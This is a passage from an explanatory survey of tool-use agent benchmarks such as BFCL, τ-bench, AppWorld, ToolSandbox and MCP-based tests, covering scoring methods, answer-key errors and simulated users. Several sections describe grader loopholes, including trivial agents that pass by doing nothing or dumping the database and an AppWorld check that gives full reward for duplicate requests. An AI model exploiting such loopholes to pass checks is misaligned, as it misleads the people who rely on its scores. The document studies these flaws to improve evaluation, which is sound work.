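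Scores also depend on the parser, the program that extracts calls from a model's text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) had to select a parser for each model, but could not establish which style of call the Velvet models' developers had trained them to write. A low score for such a model may mean that the parser missed its calls, much as WorkBench's old text format once lowered models' scores.

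### Errors in the answer key

The maintainers have corrected many mistakes in BFCL's stored solutions. The January 2025 notes describe a seven-part overhaul of the user-contributed and multi-turn data. The July notes add fixes for errors in individual tasks: a wrong date, missing flight routes between airports, a reference solution that omitted a currency conversion, and "February" misspelled as "Febuary".

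Version 2 began with 41 tasks that tested whether a model makes a call when it should, and version 4 has 16, apparently because of one correction. The total number of user-contributed tasks is still 2,251, so the maintainers probably moved the other 25 to other categories.

The maintainers don't accept every complaint. In *[BFCL] multi_turn_base_2 question clarification*, a user asked whether a directory name in a request was meant to differ from the real one. A maintainer replied that requests should resemble real life and be a reasonable challenge, since a model could copy the values from a perfectly precise request. This is a good defence when the model can list the directories and find the intended one, but it is weaker when two readings are equally sensible, because the grader accepts only the result of one.

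The tasks and their answers are also public, so a model may have seen them in training, and a high score on the older single-call tasks could partly reflect memory. The project planned to add a way to measure this contamination, but none exists yet.

*CAREFUL-Bench* was still using the software's 23 March 2026 release in November, while EvalScope's instructions specify a release from October 2025. Two papers can therefore both report results for "BFCL version 4" but use different releases, so a fair comparison needs the release number as well as the version.

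## τ-bench: a simulated customer and a database to compare

In *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in June 2024, a second language model plays the user and replies to whatever the tested model writes, whereas questions the model asks in BFCL's conversations go unanswered. The tested model acts as a customer-service agent for an online shop or an airline. It gets a written company policy, tools that read and change the company's records, and a customer whose request the policy may or may not allow. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, maintains the benchmark.

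The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), counts 13 retail tools and 12 airline tools in the original, about half of which change records. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

### One task from request to grade

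Suppose a retail customer wants to cancel an order for a desk lamp and find out how much money will come back. The task could run like this:

1. The software loads a fresh copy of the shop's database. The customer model gets instructions describing who it is and what it wants, which the agent can't see.
2. The customer writes, "I'd like to cancel an order." The agent asks who they are, looks up their record and finds the lamp.
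3. The policy allows a cancellation only while an order is "pending". The agent checks the status and asks the customer to confirm.
4. The customer agrees. The agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the order's status, and tells the customer that they will get $54.20 back.
5. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one that the reference actions would have left. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.20".

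*Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated customers, explains that the agent has to pass both checks. The text search is much cruder than the database comparison, because an agent that writes "You will not get $54.20 back" also passes the search.

Extra or missing calls hurt an agent's chance of success far more when they change records than when they only look something up. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' runs with successful reference runs. On airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changes records cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96 percent, compared with 19 percent for each extra or missing lookup. If an agent would otherwise pass half the time, one such error would lower its pass rate to about 4 percent for a call that changes records and 45 percent for a lookup. Part of this difference comes from the grading, since a lookup can't alter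 the database.

Some tasks require the agent to refuse. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. When a customer asks for such a change, the agent passes if it explains the rule and leaves the reservation alone, and fails if it cancels the flight instead.

### pass^k: succeeding every time

A company that handles the same kind of request thousands of times needs an agent that gets it right consistently. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. Attempts differ because both the agent's output and the simulated customer's wording can vary.

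If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, it succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. Nobody knows p, so researchers run the task n times and count the successes, c. Any k of those n attempts have a probability pᵏ of all being successes. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes. The share of choices that contain only successes is therefore an estimate of pᵏ that is correct on average:

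pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, a single-attempt rate of 75 percent. For three attempts in a row, the estimate is:

pass^3 = C(6,3) / C(8,3) = 20/56 ≈ 0.36

Cubing 0.75 would give 0.42, but this method gives results that are too high on average because cubing magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. The similar-looking measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here pass@3 is 100 percent, since any three of the eight attempts include at least one success.

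The benchmark's score is the average of pass^k over all tasks. In the original experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of retail tasks and 35 percent of airline tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 on retail was only about 25 percent. The project's page later listed these airline scores:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
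| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |

These models are long out of date, but GPT-4o's scores show how much its reliability varied between tasks. If it had a 42 percent chance of passing each task, its pass^4 would be about 3 percent (0.42⁴). It was 20 percent, so GPT-4o must have passed some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that stops immediately, without calling a tool or writing to the customer. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the correct final database is the same as the original, as in WorkBench's tasks that require no action. The grader also requires no particular text in these tasks, so silence passes as well as a correct refusal.

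Another agent, which printed the entire database, passed 40 percent of airline tasks and 9.6 percent of retail tasks. The additional passes came from tasks whose required text was so simple, such as "4", that it was bound to appear somewhere in the printout.

The agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k is 38 percent for any k. That is higher than GPT-4o's original airline score of 35 percent. Its pass^4 is also well above that of both models in the table, which were among the leading models of 2024.

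The 38 percent of airline tasks that the do-nothing agent passes are still useful. A real agent tries to help, so a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket is a fair test of whether it follows the policy. But the overall score mixes restraint with the ability to complete a request. An agent that scores 58 percent has passed 29 tasks. If they include all 19 that the do-nothing agent passes, it has passed only 10 of the other 31. Separate scores for the two groups would show this without any further testing.

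Zhu and colleagues made the finding while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers three matters:

- Task validity: an agent can succeed only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.
- Outcome validity: a passing grade means that the agent really completed the task.
- Reporting: the builders publish the benchmark's limitations, its margins of error and the scores of trivial agents.

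They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. τ-bench did well on the items about its environment because it needs no outside services and restores its database before each run. It lost points for its text search and for tasks that an agent can pass without doing anything.

### τ²-bench: the customer can act too

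In the first version, the customer could only talk. Barres and colleagues point out that technical support often requires the customer to do something, such as restart a phone. τ²-bench, from June 2025, keeps the retail and airline tasks and adds a telecom company whose customers have 30 tools of their own for checking and changing settings on a simulated phone.

If a customer's mobile data doesn't work abroad, for example, the agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent has to ask the customer to check the phone, interpret the reply and explain what to do next. Barres and colleagues formalize this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several players act on a shared world and each sees only part of it.

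Software builds the telecom tasks from small problems, each with three kinds of function. One kind creates the problem, for instance by turning on airplane mode. Another solves it, here by turning airplane mode off. The third checks the result, in this case that the phone has service. Combining compatible problems gives 2,285 tasks, from which the team chose 114. The software also confirms that each task passes after the full solution is applied, but not before.

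An agent that does nothing therefore can't pass a telecom task. But the grader checks only these conditions instead of comparing whole databases, so it may miss an unwanted change, such as a switch to a more expensive plan.

GPT-4.1 completed 34 percent of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 percent. When Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent all the customer's tools, scores were about 20 points higher. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of guiding another person. The simulated customer's mistakes probably explain little of it, since it made a critical error in only 6 percent of telecom conversations.

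### How far the score depends on the customer

Barres and colleagues found that simulated customers made errors in 40 percent of retail conversations, with critical errors in 12 percent. In telecom, they made errors of any kind in 16 percent. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools, because a customer who can check a simulated phone has less to make up than one working from written instructions alone.

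*τ-Knowledge* (2026), which added banking tasks, reports even fewer critical errors: 4 in 194 conversations. Two people with customer service experience labelled every customer message and counted an error as critical if it could make even a correct agent fail. Examples include invented identity details and contradictory demands. This is good evidence that the simulated customers seldom make the banking tasks impossible. It is weaker evidence on whether they behave like real people or make tasks too easy.

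An agent's score can depend heavily on which model plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the customer model, and the agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. That range could easily exceed the difference between two competing agents, so their scores are comparable only if both were tested with the same customer model.

*UserProxyBench* also checked whether each simulated customer followed its instructions. In 24.4 percent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the customer did not. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This fault changed the agent's pass rate by only 4 points, whereas a customer pursuing the wrong goal lowered it by 52. An agent can therefore score well even when the customer departs from its instructions. In telecom, the agent scored 94.7 percent with either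 Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.474 for following instructions and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.737.

The most direct test of a simulated customer is to replace it with a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did this on all 165 original tasks and kept the agent and the grading the same. *Lost in Simulation* also used τ-bench to test simulated customers, and describes them in its title as "unreliable proxies for human users". But people are too slow and expensive to use in every run, and they would not behave the same way twice. The simulated customer is a compromise much like the simulated APIs of StableToolBench, except that the simulation affects only the conversation, while ordinary code still handles every tool call.

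### Wrong answers and unclear policies

Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks on their checklist for correct reference answers and solvable tasks, because the original paper describes how people verified both. A few months later, Cuadron and colleagues checked the tasks directly and found many errors. They estimated that faults in the data limited even a perfect agent to about 70 percent on airline tasks and 92 percent on retail tasks. The same errors were still in τ²-bench.

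They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions left out necessary details. In some cases, the customer wants to pay "with the credit card" but has several cards on file. If the agent sensibly asks which one, the customer model has to pick a card because its instructions don't specify one, and the agent fails if that card differs from the reference. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified.

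Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page. Some reference answers contain the wrong passenger details or cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, and some tasks ask for flights on past dates. Princeton HAL therefore also publishes scores on the other 26 tasks.

| Thirteen agents on Princeton's leaderboard | All 50 airline tasks | 26 tasks without known faults |
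|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Average | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |

If both columns cover the same agents, those agents passed only about a quarter of the faulty tasks. The faults also hid differences in ability, since the gap between the best and worst agents grows from 37.5 to 51 points without them. Selection may explain some of the increase, because auditors have more reason to examine a task that every model fails than one that every model passes, but an 18-point rise in the average is still large enough to matter.

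Separately, in December 2025, the leaderboard team removed the results of one of its own agents because the file of worked examples it learned from contained tasks from the test (Princeton HAL, *TAU-bench Airline* page).

The maintainers released corrections in τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. Sierra's software page, *τ-Bench*, lists more than 75 fixes based on work by Cuadron and colleagues. The maintainers removed wrong reference actions, clarified instructions, repaired impossible conditions and specified what the simulated customer should accept if its first choice was unavailable. Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, also credits Anthropic with several corrections.

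These fixes changed the tasks but not the policies. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies seven airline tasks in τ²-bench for which the policy has more than one reasonable reading. One rule lets customers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin, and another lets customers in other cabins change their flights. The policy doesn't specify whether a basic economy customer may upgrade and then change the flight. Some agents allow this and others refuse, but the grader accepts only one of the two.

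τ³-bench revised all seven of these tasks, among 29 airline tasks that it changed. But it settled the upgrade question separately in two of them, allowing the upgrade followed by a change in one and refusing it in the other. Cao argues that a single clarifying sentence in the policy would have been better. That seems right, because it would also settle the question for tasks that nobody has written yet.

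Retail policies have gaps too, but Cao found no retail task that they affected. The shop's tools reject a second change to an order that is no longer pending, so an agent can't act on a wrong reading of the policy. The airline's tools don't check whether a cancellation or compensation is allowed, so the agent has to enforce the rules itself. This makes the airline tasks a better test of whether an agent follows a policy, as long as the policy is clear.

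Leaving out the seven ambiguous tasks raised GPT-5's score from 60.0 to 64.5 percent, while the scores of Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 rose by less than a point. Cao concludes that the ambiguity penalized the strongest model most. The evidence for this is thin, since GPT-5 passed only three fewer attempts at these tasks than Kimi did (9 of 28, against 12). Results also varied about 1.6 times as much between attempts on the ambiguous tasks as on the others, so a low pass^k may partly reflect a model choosing different reasonable readings of the same task.

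### What the strongest models still fail

Scores on the older tasks have risen quickly. In telecom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 49 percent was a good result in June 2025. A year later, the top telecom score in LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, an index of published results, was 95.3 percent. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* index with 91.9 percent. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* entry lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores are too high to tell them apart. Newer models have probably matched or exceeded these scores, but the indexes are a weaker guide to the best models of late 2026 than results from one laboratory that used the same customer model throughout.

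In retail, the score of 91.9 percent is almost exactly the 92 percent limit that Cuadron and colleagues estimated. If the score comes from the uncorrected tasks, errors in the benchmark could explain nearly all the remaining failures. In telecom, the few remaining failures are about as common as the critical errors by the simulated customer that Barres and colleagues counted in 2025, so these failures are weak evidence about the agents.

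The airline results are harder to interpret. The best agent on Princeton's leaderboard still failed 17 percent of its attempts at the 26 tasks without known faults, which suggests that the agent made real mistakes, though the set of tasks is small. In October 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha reported 76.7 percent on airline tasks for its model Kolibri-1. This exceeds the estimated limit of 70 percent, so either the company used a version with some tasks corrected or the estimate was too low.

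τ³-bench added a banking domain in 2026, and Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks across the four domains. The clearest failures by the models themselves are in banking, where the agent has to search 698 company documents for the relevant rules, and sometimes for tools that only the documents mention. To handle a disputed payment, for example, it may have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

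GPT-5.2 completed about 25 percent of the banking tasks in March 2026, and Kolibri-1 reached 38.1 percent in October. Even when Sierra gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 40 percent, so poor search explains some of the failures but not most of them. The simulated customer makes critical errors in about 2 percent of conversations, which is too few to explain the rest. Some of the reference answers may still be wrong, since τ³-bench's fixes included banking tasks, but a very large number would have to be wrong to account for a 60 percent failure rate.

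## AppWorld, ToolSandbox and Live API Bench: self-contained worlds of tools

τ-bench gives its agents about a dozen tools and one company's records at a time. AppWorld, ToolSandbox and Live API Bench offer more variety, and they also use live services little or not at all. Ordinary code answers nearly every call, so their tools don't invent facts or forget a booking as simulated APIs can.

| | AppWorld | ToolSandbox | Live API Bench |
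|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 457 | 34 | 2,513 |
| Who built them | The research team | Researchers at Apple, with a few live services | Researchers at IBM and a language model, from database queries |
| What the tools share | One database behind nine apps | A phone's settings, contacts, messages and reminders | Eleven databases that no tool can change |
| What the grader checks | The data after the task, and the answer | Events during the conversation | The answer |

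### AppWorld: nine apps and a hundred people

Trivedi and colleagues released AppWorld in 2024. It contains simplified versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), a study of teams of small models, the apps' database has 370,000 rows in 101 tables and covers the lives of about 100 fictional people. Some are relatives or roommates, so a task can involve several apps. An agent might look up someone's roommate in the phone contacts and then pay that roommate on Venmo.

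The agent writes Python code that calls the APIs. A short program with a loop can send a payment request to each of ten people. *Position* (2026), which argues for self-improving agents, reports that the average task involves 1.8 apps and 9.5 APIs, and that some calls need the results of earlier ones.

The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, each with three versions for different users. Developers have 105 tasks for training and 60 for checking progress, though *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) found only 90 and 57 in the public release. The test has a normal set of 168 tasks and a challenge set of 417. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) explains that the challenge set requires Amazon and Gmail, which no other set uses.

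### One dinner and its tests

Each task has a hand-written program that inspects the data after the agent stops. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each owe $24. The tests check the agent's answer, which tables it changed, whether it edited or deleted any old requests, and whether the new requests match the three shares. The agent can use any method to find out who owes money.

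| What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Requests $24 from each of the three | Pass |
| Forgets Chloe | Fail |
| Requests $42 from Chloe | Fail |
| Sends the right requests but deletes an old one | Fail |
| Sends the right requests, then asks Ana for $24 again | Pass |

The last verdict is wrong because Ana now has two requests for the same dinner. The grader stores the new requests with one entry per person, so Ana's two become one, and no test counts the requests. Abrich fixed this by adding a test that each coworker who owes money gets exactly one request.

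Abrich planted mistakes like these in 48 tasks from 16 scenarios. The tests caught all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. In 11 scenarios, repeating the last action added nothing to the database, as when an agent "likes" the same song twice. In the other five, the repeat did add data, and the tests missed it in two of them, the dinner and a task that adds songs to a queue. AppWorld's tests are therefore very good at checking that the agent did its job, but less reliable at checking that it did nothing else. Abrich tried only one kind of extra change, so the tests may have other gaps.

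Agents do make this mistake. Among AppWorld's original test runs, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those made the same request call twice, though only six left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, nine of them on a test that allowed only one request, so the gap didn't raise any of these scores. The gap could matter more in training, because Abrich identified three training methods that use the dinner task, calculate rewards from its tests, and would give full reward for asking Ana twice.

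### AppWorld scores

The best original results came from agents built on GPT-4o, which completed 48.8 percent of the normal tasks and 30.2 percent of the challenge tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge* pages. They scored 32.1 and 13.0 percent on a stricter measure, which counts a scenario only if the agent completes all three versions. If each version had an independent 48.8 percent chance of success, the stricter score on the normal set would be only about 12 percent (0.488³), so GPT-4o's reliability varied between scenarios, as it did between tasks in τ-bench. The software around the model also made a big difference, since three other GPT-4o agents completed between 32.1 and 44.6 percent of the normal tasks.

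Scores have risen a lot since then. In a July 2026 copy of Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, Qwen3-14B leads with 73.2 percent, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 62.1. The page appears to combine both test sets, because its 27.0 percent for the original GPT-4o model exactly matches the four agents' average over all 585 tasks. The best GPT-4o results would come to 35.6 percent on the same basis. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and its lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from training on AppWorld's own training tasks, which several teams now use. The lead is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-14B is better with tools in general.

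Wizwand's *Agentic Tool-use on AppWorld Normal*, an index of published results, lists a score of 89.3 percent from April 2026 on the normal set alone. Scores still depend on the software around the model. In Wizwand's *Agent Task on AppWorld Normal (test)*, DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 63.7 percent with ReAct alone and 76.2 percent when another method, ACE, is added.

### ToolSandbox: a phone with no signal

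*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller world in which tools depend on each other. `send_message` fails if cellular service is off, and the agent can't turn it on while the phone is in low-battery mode. The user mentions none of this, so the agent has to work it out from the error messages.

GPT-4o plays the user. When its instructions contained only the user's goal, it made things up in 12.4 percent of conversations. Lu and colleagues then told it what the user does and doesn't know and added an example conversation, which reduced the rate to 7.0 percent. The simulated user's errors, counting all kinds, affected about 8 percent of conversations with each of three agents, so they probably don't give any agent an advantage.

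Two of the company's experts produced the 1,032 scenarios. One started with simple requests and added complications, such as a missing detail or a disabled setting. The other tried to complete each scenario with only the information an agent would have.

### How a conversation is matched to milestones

A milestone is an event that has to happen. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. If the message is for Ana, the milestones are:

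1. Cellular service is on.
2. The agent looks up Ana with `search_contacts`.
3. After both of these, the agent calls `send_message` with the right number and text.
4. After that, the message database contains a message to exactly that number, with roughly the expected text.

The first two can happen in either order. Software compares each milestone with each turn of the conversation and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that respects the required order and has the highest average similarity. With m milestones:

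milestone score = highest possible value of (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

Here sᵢ is the similarity between milestone i and its assigned turn. A successful conversation might go like this:

| What the agent does | Milestone matched |
|---|---|
| Looks up Ana's number | 2 |
| Calls `send_message` and gets a connection error | None, because cellular service is still off |
| Turns on cellular service | 1 |
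| Calls `send_message` again, and the message goes out | 3 and 4 |

All four similarities are 1, so the score is 1. The failed call costs nothing, although ToolSandbox reports the number of turns separately.

If the agent sends the message to the wrong number, it still reaches the first two milestones. It fails the third because the call has the wrong number. For the fourth, the grader takes the geometric mean of the similarities for the number and the text, which is √(0 × 1) = 0 even if the text is perfect. The agent therefore scores 0.5 even though the message went to the wrong number. An average score of 73 percent in ToolSandbox doesn't mean that the agent completed 73 percent of the tasks.

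Partial credit helps developers see where an agent went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o turned on the necessary settings and requested the phone's location but ran out of turns before finishing. Checking only the final data would show that the run failed, but not that the agent had completed those steps.

But milestones also dictate some of the steps the agent must take. If the agent found Ana's number in an old message with `search_messages`, it would miss the second milestone and lose a quarter of the score, even though Ana got the right message. AppWorld's tests and τ-bench's database comparison let the agent look up information however it chooses.

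### Minefields

Lu and colleagues also introduced minefields, events that must not happen. If any part of a conversation matches a minefield, the score is 0, no matter how many milestones the agent reached. They use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete because they have removed a necessary tool. In one such task, the agent can calculate the difference between two times but can't find out the current time. Calling `timestamp_diff` is a minefield because the agent would have to guess one of the inputs. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0.

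Like BFCL's requests that no function can serve, these tasks can give a high score to a model that fails to call tools. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 percent on them, against 42.0 for GPT-4o, but only 9.5 percent on tasks that need several calls, where GPT-4o scored 80.1. Lu and colleagues call Mistral-7B's high score a side effect, because the model often didn't recognise that it should call a tool at all and so avoided the minefields.

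Minefields also catch only the mistakes their designers thought of. Abrich describes a separate audit by Sun (2026), who altered the final data of correct runs in ToolSandbox, AppWorld and τ²-bench. The official graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes, and the ten they missed were all side effects in ToolSandbox. ToolSandbox's designers can add a check that nothing else in a particular database has changed, but they have to decide where to use it.

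### ToolSandbox scores

GPT-4o had the highest overall score on ToolSandbox in 2024, at 73.0 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 69.2. The best open model reached 31.4. When tools depended on the phone's settings, GPT-4 scored 69.2 percent, below the weaker GPT-3.5 at 82.6. GPT-4 tended to make several calls at once, for example turning on cellular service and sending the message in the same step. ToolSandbox always runs such calls in the least favourable order, so the message fails. This is a little harsher than a real phone, where the calls might sometimes run in the right order, but an agent that relies on that should still lose points.

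Searches for weather and stocks still use outside web services, some of them from RapidAPI. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results harder to reproduce and suggest a cache like StableToolBench's.

### Live API Bench: questions turned into tools

BIRD-SQL is a collection of databases with questions written by people and the queries that answer them in SQL, a language for searching databases. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) converts the queries for 11 of these databases into tools. The tools are "live" in that they run when a model calls them, but they run on the researcher's own computer and don't connect to web services. The benchmark appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

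The tools come in three styles. For the question "What's Angela Sanders's major?", a model would need to do the following:

| Style | How the model gets the answer | Tools available per question | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | Filters students by first name, then by last name, and retrieves the major, all with general tools | 7 | 2.7 |
| SEL | Takes the same steps with narrower tools, including one that retrieves only the major | 49 | 2.9 |
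| REST | Calls one tool designed for this kind of question | 125 | 1 |

The last two columns are averages over all questions. Elder and colleagues wrote the seven SLOT tools and created the SEL tools by giving each option of a general tool its own function. For REST, the language model Mistral Large wrote the code. The team kept only examples in which the tools gave the same result as the original query, so every question has a verified answer.

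The completion rate is the share of questions for which the model's calls lead to that answer. The tools only read data, so the benchmark doesn't need to check for unwanted changes, but it also can't test whether an agent books, pays or deletes correctly.

Elder and colleagues first had ten models write all their calls before seeing any results. They then ran four of the models as ReAct agents, which read each result before making the next call.

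| Style | Best model, all calls in advance | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7% | 15% |
| SEL | 16% | 17% |
| REST | 47% | 50% |

The 7 to 47 percent range in the paper's summary therefore refers to the best model in each style. Several models completed none of the SLOT or SEL questions. The 50 percent figure for agents applies only to REST, where a single call is enough.

Seeing the results of calls can help, as one football question shows. It asks about a player on 22 February 2013, but the database stores extra characters after each date, so a search for the date alone finds nothing. The tool descriptions don't mention the extra characters, so a model that writes its calls in advance has to guess. An agent can look at the data and shorten the dates before searching.

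When Elder and colleagues let GPT-4o write SQL, it answered 39 percent of the SLOT questions, compared with 3 percent using the tools. Llama 3.3 70B answered 45 percent with SQL and 0 percent with the tools. The questions themselves were therefore not the main obstacle. Most SLOT failures came from output that didn't follow the required format, so the low scores partly measure how well a model copes with an unfamiliar way of writing linked calls. In the REST style, GPT-4o did better with tools (38 percent) than with SQL (29 percent).

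Choosing the right tool was also difficult. When the team removed 90 percent of the REST tools, always keeping the correct one, GPT-4o's agent had only about a dozen to choose from but still completed only 71 percent of the questions. All the tested models are old by late-2026 standards, so the differences between styles are now more informative than the scores.

### Are these worlds too clean?

The main objection to closed worlds is that real services are messier and more varied. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) argues that benchmarks with mock tools leave out many of the difficulties of using real ones. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) says that mock tools limit how well scores predict real performance. Both claims are plausible, but neither passage supports them with a measurement. The objection clearly applies to the REST style, in which nearly every question has a tool built to answer it, because real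 services rarely offer such tools.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took 199 requests from five clean benchmarks, including API-Bank and BFCL, and added problems that developers had met in real systems. Typing errors and rewording lowered the accuracy of 21 models by less than 5 percent. A temporary error on the first call lowered it by about 30 percent, and misleading information about the tools by about 40 percent.

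These results suggest that tests without tool failures overestimate how well models would do with unreliable tools. Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail every time, so the loss in practice depends on how often tools fail. If the first call failed in one of every twenty requests, the loss would be closer to 1.5 percent, though a long task has many more calls that can fail. Except for o4-mini, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may recover better. A closed world can also include such errors, as ToolSandbox does when cellular service is off.

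A benchmark that overestimates every model by the same amount still ranks them correctly. It is more misleading if some models' scores fall much more than others' when they move to real tools, and the average drops don't show whether this happens.

Evidence on whether benchmark tools are too narrow is mixed. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and compared their tools' descriptions with those in two benchmarks, BFCL and UltraTool. Near-duplicates made up 2.8 percent of the real tools, 16.7 percent of BFCL's and 0.3 percent of UltraTool's, so BFCL is more repetitive than the real tools but UltraTool is not. Optional safety labels were missing from 58.8 percent of tools in the random sample and 41.5 percent in a curated one, so hand-picking servers makes real tools look better labelled than they are. Afsar's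 comparison with the benchmarks covers only descriptions, and tools with equally realistic descriptions could still behave very differently.

Li and colleagues' survey of environments for agents finds that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on how closely it resembles the real one. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark with simulated versions of apps such as Slack and Notion, measures this resemblance by recording calls to the real apps, sending the same calls to the simulated ones, and comparing the responses. The same could be done for AppWorld's simulated Gmail and Spotify, using test accounts on the real services.

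To show that scores also carry over, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks in both the simulated and real environments, as Guo and colleagues did with MirrorAPI. High scores on AppWorld are good evidence that an agent can plan across several apps and write working code, but weaker evidence that it could manage a real inbox.

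## MCP-Atlas and DynamicMCPBench: testing on live servers again

AppWorld's team had to build all 457 of its tools. After Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, companies and volunteers soon began publishing working tools in a common format, so benchmark builders could use those instead of writing their own.

Before MCP, each AI application needed its own connector for each service. Schlapbach (2026) explains in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* that N applications and M services then require N × M connectors, but only N + M if they all use the same protocol. For 20 applications and 100 services, that means 120 connectors instead of 2,000. With MCP, the application connects to a server, requests a list of its tools, and passes their descriptions to the model. A researcher can therefore add dozens of tools to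 a benchmark with little new code.

MCP standardizes the messages but not the services behind them. A stock-price server returns today's price, and its developer can rename a parameter or shut the server down, as ToolBench's API developers could. Some teams avoided the problem by running the servers themselves. *MCPAgentBench* began with more than 20,000 tools from public collections but tests models on 141 local servers, because remote ones make results hard to reproduce. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025) offers 70 servers in a single package that needs no separate API accounts, and relies on a model judge to handle changing data.

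### Grading an answer that changes

The correct answer to some requests, such as listing the five newest issues in a software project, can change from one day to the next. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses programs that look up the current answer. Its 231 tasks use 11 servers and 84 checks. Four of the checks test the format, 32 compare the answer with a fixed value, such as a past stock price, and 48 fetch the correct value during the test, such as the price of a future flight. GPT-5 had the highest score in 2025, at 43.7 percent. The checks don't depend on a judge's opinion, but somebody has to write them and repair them when a service changes.

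*MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) scores models without reference answers. Code checks whether each call named a real tool, had valid arguments and ran. A model judge then reads the answer and a summary of the trajectory, and rates qualities such as whether the evidence supports the answer. GPT-5 scored 0.749 on the 104 tasks, which is not the share it completed. The published averages fit a formula in which the code checks make up a quarter of the score, and nearly every model does well on those checks. They account for more than half of the 0.428 scored by the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

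*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs a reference solution at the same time as the tested model. Each of its 101 tasks has a plan that lists the tool calls, their arguments and the code for processing the results. Experts spent about 120 hours correcting the plans and tried each one at least three times. GPT-4.1 follows the plan while the tested model works from the user's request alone, and GPT-4.1 then judges whether the two results agree. For a request about the newest issues in the Kubernetes project, the plan searches GitHub for open issues, sorts them by date, and writes the first five to a file. Both models should find the same five, unless somebody opens a new issue between the two searches. GPT-5 scored highest, at 58.4 percent.

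This method depends on correct plans, but one published example appears to have a wrong one. The user wants the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the plan searches for "AI art generator tutorial". If the evaluation used that plan, a model that searched for the user's exact words could find different videos and fail.

Running both solutions together also doesn't make scores from different months fully comparable. One task asks for every Airbnb listing in a narrow price range within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena. If three listings qualify in March and thirty in September, a model tested in September has a harder task, even though the reference is correct both times.

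### MCP-Atlas: grading an answer claim by claim

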